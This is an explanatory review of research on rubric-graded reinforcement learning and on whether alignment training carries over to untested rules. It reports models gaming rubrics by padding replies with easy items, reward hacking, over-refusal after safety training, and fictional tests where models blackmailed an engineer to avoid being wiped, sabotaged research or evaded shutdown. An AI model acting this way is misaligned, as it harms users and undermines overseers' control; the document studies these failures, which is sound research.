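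The unscored qualities in these experiments are also qualities of the rewarded replies themselves. Completeness and conciseness compete within each reply, much as the shop's clauses 6 and 7 do. Clause 9, on checking before changing an order, applies late in long conversations, where these experiments are a poor guide.

### Errors by the judge

A rubric score can rise without any improvement in the replies if the judge credits criteria that the replies don't meet, or if the model exploits gaps in the rubric, which can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. For each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini)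 to compute the reward and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, evaluated the replies but had no influence on training.

When the panel and the training judge apply the same rubric to the same reply, any disagreement must come from the judging. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge on medical prompts, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Judges made three kinds of error about equally often: they credited a compound requirement when the reply met only part of it, credited something the reply only implied, or accepted a statement that was only on the right topic.

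Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested this more directly. They took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for a criterion and used another model to delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. In one example, the criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives, and the judge credits a reply that only mentions that guidelines vary by region.

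In these failures, the clause has a test, but the test measures it poorly. A developer can find them by having a better judge regrade the same replies, but regrading with the same rubric won't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

### What the rubrics leave out

To look for gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical run with the strong judge and had the panel compare the trained model with the starting model on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. The judges also rated the replies on five qualities and overall, from 1 to 7, without the rubrics:

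| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Some unscored qualities got worse, rather than just failing to improve. The theorem on unmentioned attributes would predict that they fall to their minimum, but none did, and safety hardly changed. All three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower overall.

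The judges who worked without rubrics had instructions that favored the starting model. They had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, and the trained model's replies were almost three times as long. On a given prompt, replies that met more of the criteria on what to include tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger share of them. A patient who reads the longer reply still sees more false statements. But the figures don't show that the model's individual claims became less accurate, and different instructions could have changed the 78.4 percent margin.

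Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kinds of criteria rubrics contain. They used a model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded including something (a fact, a disclaimer, a format) and 8.6 percent rewarded avoiding something. The exact split depends on how one counts mixed criteria, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026), for example, groups with criteria about what to avoid. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric's author can list the facts a reply should contain but not every way it could mislead. During training, the success rate of the model being trained rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent on criteria about what to include and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent on criteria about what to avoid.

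This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they trained each configuration only once, so some of the results could be due to chance differences between runs. They also repeated the comparison on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the smaller drop in this rating, because the model had not trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave the rating did not use them. A more likely reason is that the replies to these prompts grew less, to 1.7 times their original length.

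Replacing the weak training judge with the strong one also reduced the fall in overall quality, by more than half on medical prompts and by about four-fifths on science prompts. A developer who sees untested qualities decline should therefore check the judge as well as look for missing criteria.

### When the rubric includes a quality but doesn't protect it

A quality can also decline when the rubric includes it. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained a small model on chat prompts and tracked its scores on the criteria for concise replies. Those scores fell steadily while the total rubric score rose. Xia and colleagues attribute the decline to the rubric's weights, because the qualities that improved were weighted much more heavily than those that stagnated or fell.

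They then changed the reward to compare replies separately on each group of related criteria, with every group counting equally. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, the model's average score late in training rose from 67.4 under the ordinary reward to 72.5. The score under the ordinary reward had peaked earlier at 70.8, and even after falling it was above the starting model's 61.8. Averaging the groups' raw scores did worse than the ordinary reward, at 64.8, because groups with widely spread scores dominated the average.

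Criteria with equal weights can also differ in how much they influence the reward. If a judge gives an average score of 0.9 to replies that meet criterion A and 0.1 to those that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for criterion B, then meeting A adds four times as much to the reward as meeting B. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such differences in practice. Correcting them with the true labels reduced the share of groups of replies that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, partly because the correction also magnified the noise in criteria where the judge could barely tell which replies met them.

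In *QUBRIC* (2026), success on criteria that told the model what it must not do fell by 30 percentage points during training, while success on criteria that rewarded reasoning rose by 91, even though the two kinds had about the same weight. This happened because replies grew 56 percent longer, and those that explained more also strayed outside the limits. When *QUBRIC* designed the prompts and rubrics together, every category of criterion improved, so the conflict depended on the training material as well as the requirements.

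### Easy criteria that make up for missed ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger fall and offers a different explanation. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub and evaluated the model on HealthBench in two ways. The rubric score measures how well replies meet the detailed checklist for each conversation. The appropriateness score uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. Across three training runs, the average rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and the average appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

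One test prompt reads "My baby has a fever." The trained model's answer is 10,890 characters long and fails both of the physicians' criteria for this case, including the one on clear referrals.

The size of the fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agreement with physicians (0.62) is close to the average physician's (0.65). A judge from the same family as the one used in training recorded a fall of 8.2 points, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 28.1. GPT-5.6-luna scored the starting model at only 33.7 and the trained one at 14.4. Scores fell under all three judges, but the claim that appropriateness fell by half is less certain.

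*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to how criteria are added together. In a weighted sum, each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward no matter how hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether a child needs emergency care, and the reminder is far easier to produce. A model can therefore make up for missing the decision by adding easy items.

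This incentive is visible before any training. The experimenters edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the training reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts each checklist's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. For its sofa question, the shop could put the admission of uncertainty, the refund rule and the tracking link into one group worth 0.8, and the offer to speak to a person and the ban on discounts into another worth 0.2. The misleading reply then earns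 0.2 instead of 0.6. It can earn the other 0.8 only if it says that the date is an estimate.

Suppose the assistant states the refund rule in 90 percent of replies, gives the link in 90 percent, and admits uncertainty in only 20 percent, and that these events are independent. Under the sum, a small increase in the rate of admitting uncertainty raises the expected reward by 0.4 times that increase, compared with 0.2 times for the refund rule. Under grouping, the multiplier is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, for admitting uncertainty and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.14, for the refund rule. Improving on the requirement the assistant usually misses now raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much as an equal improvement on the one it usually meets, instead of twice as much.

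Grouping can remove credit for partial success. The short reply that only admits the date is an estimate now earns nothing, because it completes neither group. When the experimenters merged the whole medical checklist into a single group, all the replies in about two-thirds of the sets received the same reward, so the algorithm learned nothing from those sets.

The controls below all start from the same 4-billion-parameter model:

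| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
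| Weighted sum plus one general criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the general criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter replies barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help. Grouping the existing criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8, which still left the model well below its starting level.

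Penalizing drift from the starting model also reduced the damage, as it did in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but the rubric score rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with a weaker penalty had a higher rubric score, 30.5, and slightly lower appropriateness, 48.0. Stopping training early would have protected appropriateness less reliably. In a repeat of the weighted-sum experiment, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 training steps.

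Training by imitation gave a very different result. The experimenters trained the same model on sample replies released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the rubric score also rose. Choosing examples by rubric score is evidently much safer than rewarding the score directly, at least when the examples are also good in other ways.

### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

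The results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that the medical criteria are partly responsible for the fall, although the paper states that they are not. Adding one general criterion to every checklist recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the old criteria did, even though the reward was still a weighted sum. The new criterion was that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Using both ProRubric and the new criterion recovered 17.1 points, close to the sum of their separate effects, but left 11 points unexplained.

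The general criterion is a fairly favorable test of the gap explanation, because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria and carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, between a sixth and a third of the new total. But the training judge applied it badly. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the starting model's replies that had failed this criterion and found 52 percent of the failures unwarranted. Training with a better judge might have recovered more.

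The evidence for the aggregation explanation is also partly confounded. ProRubric's failure conditions fill gaps in the original checklist by adding prohibitions. A judge that gives one overall score can also mark a reply down for padding that no criterion mentions. The clearest evidence comes from the version that groups the original criteria without changing their wording. All three of its training runs beat all three runs with the ordinary sum.

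The explanations also depend on each other. Padding raises the score only if the rubric doesn't penalize it enough, and it can offset a missed emergency only if the reward adds the scores for the two together. If the rubric included every important quality at the right weight, adding the scores would do no harm as long as the true value of a reply were also a sum. In medicine it isn't, because no number of useful reminders makes up for failing to send a patient to hospital.

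Other work supports filling gaps in the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model search for bad replies that earned full marks and another repair the rubric. For example, if a rubric checks only whether a reply names Paris as the capital of France, a reply that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead added criteria during training, as new faults appeared, and gained up to 8 percentage points over fixed rubrics written by people. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), by contrast, leaves out criteria at random during training.

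A developer with a partly tested specification needs tests for more clauses if gaps are the problem. If compensation is the problem, the developer should require an acceptable result on each important clause instead of rewarding an average. The shop could do this for clause 4, on unapproved discounts, but not for clause 7, which has no test. Removing the incentive to pad replies might still protect clause 7 indirectly.

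### Domains without a decline

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing. It scored replies in all four domains on four general criteria for appropriateness, and asked two judges, without showing them a rubric, which model's replies they preferred. The percentages exclude ties and cases where a judge changed its answer when the replies swapped places.

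| Domain | Change in appropriateness, in points | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 34% | 6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 100% | 99% |

Writing improved on every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. Appropriateness fell mostly because of repetition and unnecessary material. Optimizing a rubric score can therefore make one quality worse without making replies worse overall.

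In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's more complete answers but gave nearly all of them a failing grade for including unnecessary material. Whether the trained model is worse depends on how much weight completeness gets relative to focus. The same is true of Mahmoud and colleagues' result, where the judges were instructed to give considerable weight to focus and accuracy.

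The structure of the medical rubrics may explain why medicine suffered most. Naming an item without discussing it raised the training reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, and slightly lowered it in science. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't supply just by naming it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not explain why writing improved.

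Some rubrics have also worked well. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on expert-written rubrics substantially improved instruction following and performance on agentic tasks, and that these gains transferred. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model learned to rewrite search queries, and outside models rated the resulting answers higher as the training reward rose. The experimenters had first checked that the rubric ranked queries as experts did and predicted how useful people found the search results. A search query also leaves much less room for padding than a medical answer does.

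All the models in which unscored qualities declined had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of up to 32 billion parameters, but only to study errors by the weak judge. In the one available comparison, from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 8-billion-parameter model's appropriateness started higher than the 4-billion one's and fell further, from 62.5 to 29.5. A more capable model might still be less prone to compensation, because a model that reliably makes the right emergency decision has nothing to compensate for.

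## Experiments on whether training carries over to untrained rules

In the rubric experiments, training neglected some qualities of the same replies it rewarded. But most untested clauses of a specification apply to other kinds of request, to long conversations, or to tasks in which the model uses tools. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether training carries over to situations like these by training models on one set of requests or situations and measuring their behavior in another. Behavior outside the training data usually improved, though by very different amounts, and in a few cases it got worse.

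### From 25 formatting rules to 58 new ones

The simplest of these experiments uses rules that a short program can check, such as a word limit. IFEval, a popular benchmark of such rules, contains 25 types of constraint. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored over 80 percent on it, and developers had begun to build training data from its list of constraints, as Nvidia did for its Nemotron-4 340B model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had learned to follow precise instructions in general. It introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 percent on it.

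Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores can't establish that alone, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and a model trained on neither list might well do worse on the harder one. Their training experiment is more informative. They used reinforcement learning to train a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 25 IFEval constraint types and 29 additional ones, none of which appears in IFBench. Programs checked each constraint and supplied the reward.

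| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (25 types used in training) | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench (58 types not used in training) | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 |

Performance rose by 19 points on the untrained constraints in IFBench and by 11 points on the trained ones in IFEval. But training eliminated only 26 percent of the failures on IFBench, compared with 59 percent on IFEval. Whether the untrained constraints were relatively neglected therefore depends on whether improvement is measured in points or as the share of failures eliminated, though performance on them clearly did not decline. The improvement on IFBench was also uneven, with success rising from 7.0 to 48.1 percent on constraints about words but only from 45.3 to 53.1 percent on counting constraints.

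General chat quality declined because the reward depended only on whether responses met the constraints, not on how well they did the task. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to avoid repeating words even when this makes the recipe worse.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tracked this problem during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released for training. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 43.0, but its scores on two outside benchmarks with broader requirements fell from 39.2 to 37.4 and from 32.4 to 31.6. Its median reply to a set of validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. Replies shrank because nothing in the reward favored content, whereas the rubrics in the earlier experiments rewarded content and made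 replies longer. When Goldstein and colleagues gave most of the reward to constraints on what a text must contain, the replies did not collapse and the two outside scores rose slightly, by 0.9 and 0.3 points. But IFBench rose by only 0.8 points, so this training preserved the model's performance on the task without teaching it much about new formatting rules.

Small differences between training and testing can affect how well a model follows a rule, even when the rule is the same. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as those trained on the matching range, and often better. If the furniture shop trained its assistant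 only on 300-word limits, it could not count on the assistant to follow clause 6, which requires replies under 150 words.

Goldstein and colleagues have models draft a document under some constraints that apply to one section of an outline and others that apply to the whole text. Training Qwen3-32B only on section constraints raised its score on whole-text constraints from 0.604 to 0.805, about two-thirds of the gain from training on both, which raised it to 0.896. Training only on whole-text constraints produced about half of the possible gain on section constraints. More capable models are also weaker on whole-text constraints. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 on section constraints and 0.71 on whole-text constraints.

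### Training close to the test and far from it

Formatting rules are easy to check, but the untested clauses of a specification mostly require judgment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of judgment that Anthropic had found in its own models. In one fictional test, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22 percent of cases.

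Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to a gap in what the training covered. Almost all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models used mainly for chatting, but the good behavior did not fully carry over to a model acting on its own. The shop's clause 9, on checking before changing an order, could fail for the same reason, because none of the tested clauses involves the assistant taking action.

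The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model to imitate them. To improve the replies, they then gave the model extra instructions during generation, such as to reflect on its uncertainty and reject deception, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaves correctly in both datasets, but in the second it explains its ethical reasons at greater length. Finally, they tried a dataset of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

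| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On these tests, training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size. The datasets differed more on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures of this kind. The model trained on advice scored best overall for misaligned behavior on an older version of the assessment.

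Released models followed the same pattern. Anthropic used the scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from the training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on the scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Training on replies that give advice is not enough on its own. In the last step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution in its context. Without this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. The content of the replies therefore mattered at least as much as how far the training data differed from the test.

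Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data similar to a test makes the test worse at detecting problems. Suppose the shop keeps clause 9 out of training and tests it with long simulated chats in which customers change a delivery address. If the assistant asks for confirmation in those chats, it probably also asks before canceling an order for a chair, since nothing has taught it to treat addresses differently. If the shop then trains on other simulated address changes, the assistant may learn to ask only about addresses. Its result on clause 9 would improve but tell the shop less about how it handles other changes. This can happen even if the shop never trains on a prompt from the test, so to keep a clause held out, a developer also has to exclude close imitations of its test from training.

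By that standard, the three fictional tests were only partly held out from the advice experiment. The researchers tried many versions of their datasets, and Anthropic's process is to keep changing a solution until it does well on a held-out test. When researchers use a test this way, its results influence their choice of training data, so its final score will tend to be too high. The broader assessment is better evidence if it had less influence on those choices.

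Training against a benchmark can still improve the behavior it measures beyond that benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training methods against public benchmarks for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once while preserving general ability, which makes it harder for a narrow fix to succeed. But a second test of deception is closer to the training than a test of a different clause would be.

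### Teaching the document itself

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the constitution instead of examples of good conduct. They generated documents about how Claude behaves and why, written like ordinary web text, and fictional stories about AIs that act well. The stories were not about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly discuss the situations in the tests. Training on a large set of these documents and stories still reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent.

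Their explanation is that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned before its safety training, including how AIs behave in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If so, the documents and stories work by changing the model's expectations of AI characters in general. Throughout later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, models trained on the documents still did better than a model that was not trained on them.

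There is some evidence that this training did not fully work. Afterward, a model still gave different answers when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what the model itself believes. A model can evidently know what a specification contains without fully following it, although knowing the specification and following it tended to improve together across the experimental models.

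### Leaving out parts of a specification

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tested what happens when part of a specification is missing. They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, which wrote its own training material from the specification. The specification was based largely on Claude's constitution and had three chapters, on being safe, ethical and helpful.

The model first turned 935 short scenarios into about 7,100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has authorized an action, so that the right response to one is wrong for the other. The model also wrote a rubric for each prompt, checked the prompts and rubrics against the specification, and revised those that failed. For training by imitation, it wrote 16 replies to each prompt while it could see the specification. Of the replies that fully satisfied the specification,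 the one with the best rubric score was used for training. A separate version used reinforcement learning instead, with the same model as judge.

The training prompts were all single questions in a chat, but two of the four main safety tests had the model act as an agent over many steps. On Agentic Misalignment, a set of dilemmas like those Kutasov and colleagues used, harmful actions fell from 79.1 percent to 3.8 percent after imitation and to 9.0 percent after reinforcement learning. On AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests with tools, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.8 after imitation and to 14.9 after reinforcement learning. AgentHarm also includes harmless tasks that need the same tools, and performance on those stayed at about 77.

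Zhang and colleagues then varied which parts of the specification the model saw while writing its replies. With only the safety chapters, misaligned behavior fell the most, but performance on the harmless tasks dropped from 76.6 to 66.8. With only the chapter on helpfulness, training barely reduced compliance with harmful requests, though it improved results on the dilemmas somewhat. Performance on the harmless tasks dropped even though the training prompts presumably still included requests that deserved help, since the model had written them from the full document. The drop of about 10 points seems too large to be chance, because scores on these tasks ranged only from 73.0 to 79.1 when the researchers varied the amount of training data.

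This is the clearest case in these experiments of training making a model worse at a requirement it wasn't trained on. It fits the view that some requirements are substitutes, because a model that learns only to avoid harm can do so by refusing more. A shop that trained its assistant only on clauses that forbid things, such as 1 and 4, would risk a similar decline on every clause that requires the assistant to help.

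Another experiment changed the reward. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward is the share of the prompt's rubric criteria that a reply meets, multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections that it satisfies. A reply that meets three of four criteria and satisfies six of eight sections gets 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A reply that meets none of the criteria gets zero, however many sections it satisfies.

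With the sections alone as the reward, AgentHarm's harm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. The test has only 176 harmful tasks, so chance may explain part of that rise, but the score certainly did not improve. With the rubrics alone, the harm score fell to 16.1, but training did little to improve behavior on the dilemmas. Replacing narrow tests with a single judgment on the whole specification would therefore not have solved the problem of untested clauses here, possibly because the broad judgment was too lenient. In a pilot with simpler prompts, the specification judge passed every sampled reply that the model had written with the specification in view. When every reply passes, all replies get the same reward, so training cannot favor the better ones.

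The improvement also depended partly on whether the model reasoned before answering:

| Model | Harmful actions in dilemmas, with reasoning | Without reasoning | Harmless tasks, with reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1 | 84.0 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| After imitation | 3.8 | 38.4 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 32.5 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

With reasoning switched off, both trained models still did better than the original, but much of the gain disappeared. A developer who tests a model with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money can't assume the results still apply.

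Refusals make one of the other tests, which measures how often a model pursues power or evades shutdown, harder to interpret. The rate of such behavior fell from 56.6 to 19.7 percent after imitation training, but it also fell to 17.1 percent in the untrained model when Zhang and colleagues switched reasoning off. They attribute the drop without reasoning to more refusals. A low score may therefore mean only that the model refuses more often.

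### Training on traits instead of tests

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran the broadest test of carry-over, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for each trait in twelve domains, from medicine to creative writing, and wrote criteria for grading the replies. These conversations replaced 5 percent of an ordinary reinforcement learning run. The researchers also trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

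The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of this dataset, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. Another model, whose added conversations were all about health, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On one that offers opportunities to cheat at impossible programming tasks, its score rose from 13.6 to 40.0 (higher is better). A model whose added data excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations.

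Seven of the ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original reward, but none did when the experimenters used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. Exposure to difficult situations was therefore not enough without grading that identified what was good about a reply.

As a side effect, training made the model refuse more often. It refused 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model. In everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues show that refusals don't explain the overall result, because the trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations even when counting only prompts that neither model refused.

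The results on OpenAI's own Model Spec suite are less reassuring. Refusals rose from 13.5 to 24.1 percent. On prompts that neither model refused, the score rose only from 0.792 to 0.808, so much of the gain in measured compliance may come from refusing more. A refusal can satisfy a clause that limits what the model does but break one that requires it to help, and a single score for the suite doesn't separate these effects.

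Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that alignment evaluations partly measure a few general tendencies, so improving one raises many scores at once. To check, they compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. If these tendencies largely determined the scores, models that ranked high on one evaluation would rank high on most others. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, since shuffled scores almost never averaged above 0.03, but too weak to predict one score well from another. Controlling for general ability lowered it to 0.063. Even two evaluations that both measure reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

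This is consistent with the training results, because released models differ in many ways at once, and those differences can hide a shared tendency that a controlled experiment brings out. The experiment shows that a developer can improve many behaviors with one kind of training, but not that a developer can infer how a finished model does on the untested clauses from its results on the tested ones.

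### When bad behavior spreads

Carry-over can also be harmful. A model that learns one narrow kind of bad behavior can then behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models that learned to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and deceive people on unrelated subjects.

Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. In a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, this directly lowered scores on two health benchmarks by 0.30 to 0.35. The model's score also fell by 0.27 on the Model Spec suite and by 0.46 on a set of general questions about alignment. In the model trained on beneficial traits, the same training lowered the Model Spec score by only 0.16 and the alignment score by only 0.07. The experiment doesn't establish that the traits caused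 these smaller drops, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also have made the model harder to change.

A faulty test, such as the judge that failed models for explaining CPR, can reward bad behavior by mistake, even though no developer would deliberately reward dangerous medical advice. Training on that judge's verdicts might also teach the more general habit of self-protection that Askell and colleagues worry about. Nobody has measured how wrong a test must be before training on it harms behavior the test doesn't cover. The experiments on emergent misalignment used flagrantly bad examples, and a subtly wrong rubric may have a much smaller effect.

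### Reasons, varied data and breadth

Giving reasons seems to help. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, adding ethical reasoning to otherwise correct replies reduced harmful actions from 15 to 3 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that a specification reduced to the titles of its principles worked less well than the full text. But in the same experiment, a specification that expanded each principle with more detailed rules did about as well as one that explained the values behind it. The benefit may therefore come from detail, whether or not the detail gives reasons. These results give some support to Anthropic's preference for explaining its rules, but they don't show that a long list of rules generalizes badly.

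Varied data also helps if it varies in the right respects. Kutasov and colleagues started with safety training made up of simple chats, then added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. These additions made performance on the fictional dilemmas improve faster. The amount of data matters less. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using each of the 935 scenarios about once reduced harmful actions from 79.1 to 9.8 percent, and using each about twice reduced them to 1.1 percent. Using each four or eight times gave 3.3 and 3.8 percent, respectively. The health-only experiment suggests that training does not need to cover varied subjects if it rewards a broad range of good behavior.

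The breadth of the specification matters most where requirements conflict. Omitting helpfulness from the specification made the model less useful, and omitting content from the formatting reward made its replies almost empty. In each case, the model could do better on the remaining requirements by sacrificing the missing one. Before training, a developer could look for untested clauses that the model could sacrifice in this way, such as the shop's clause 7, which competes with clause 6 for words.

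Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a summary of experience, not an experiment, but it comes from the company that ran the advice experiment and applied the lessons to its own models. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe what worked best after many attempts, and their first attempt, training on scenarios like the test, failed in the way Lindsey describes.

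### Named rules and broad behaviors

Most of these studies did not measure compliance with individual clauses. Kutasov and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues counted blackmail, sabotage, compliance with harmful requests and similar behaviors. A specification forbids these, but they are only a small and unusually serious part of what it covers. Chen and colleagues likewise measured ten broad failures. None of the three studies reported whether a model became more or less likely to admit uncertainty about a delivery date or to bring up old orders for no reason.

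Pyatkin and colleagues tested models on separate, named requirements that they had kept out of training, but these constraints are far simpler than most clauses, and the results are reported by category. Jagadeesh and colleagues used tests written for the clauses of a real specification, the Model Spec, but report one score for the whole suite. Their training data also covered traits such as honesty and fairness, which the Model Spec also requires, so its clauses were not really untrained.

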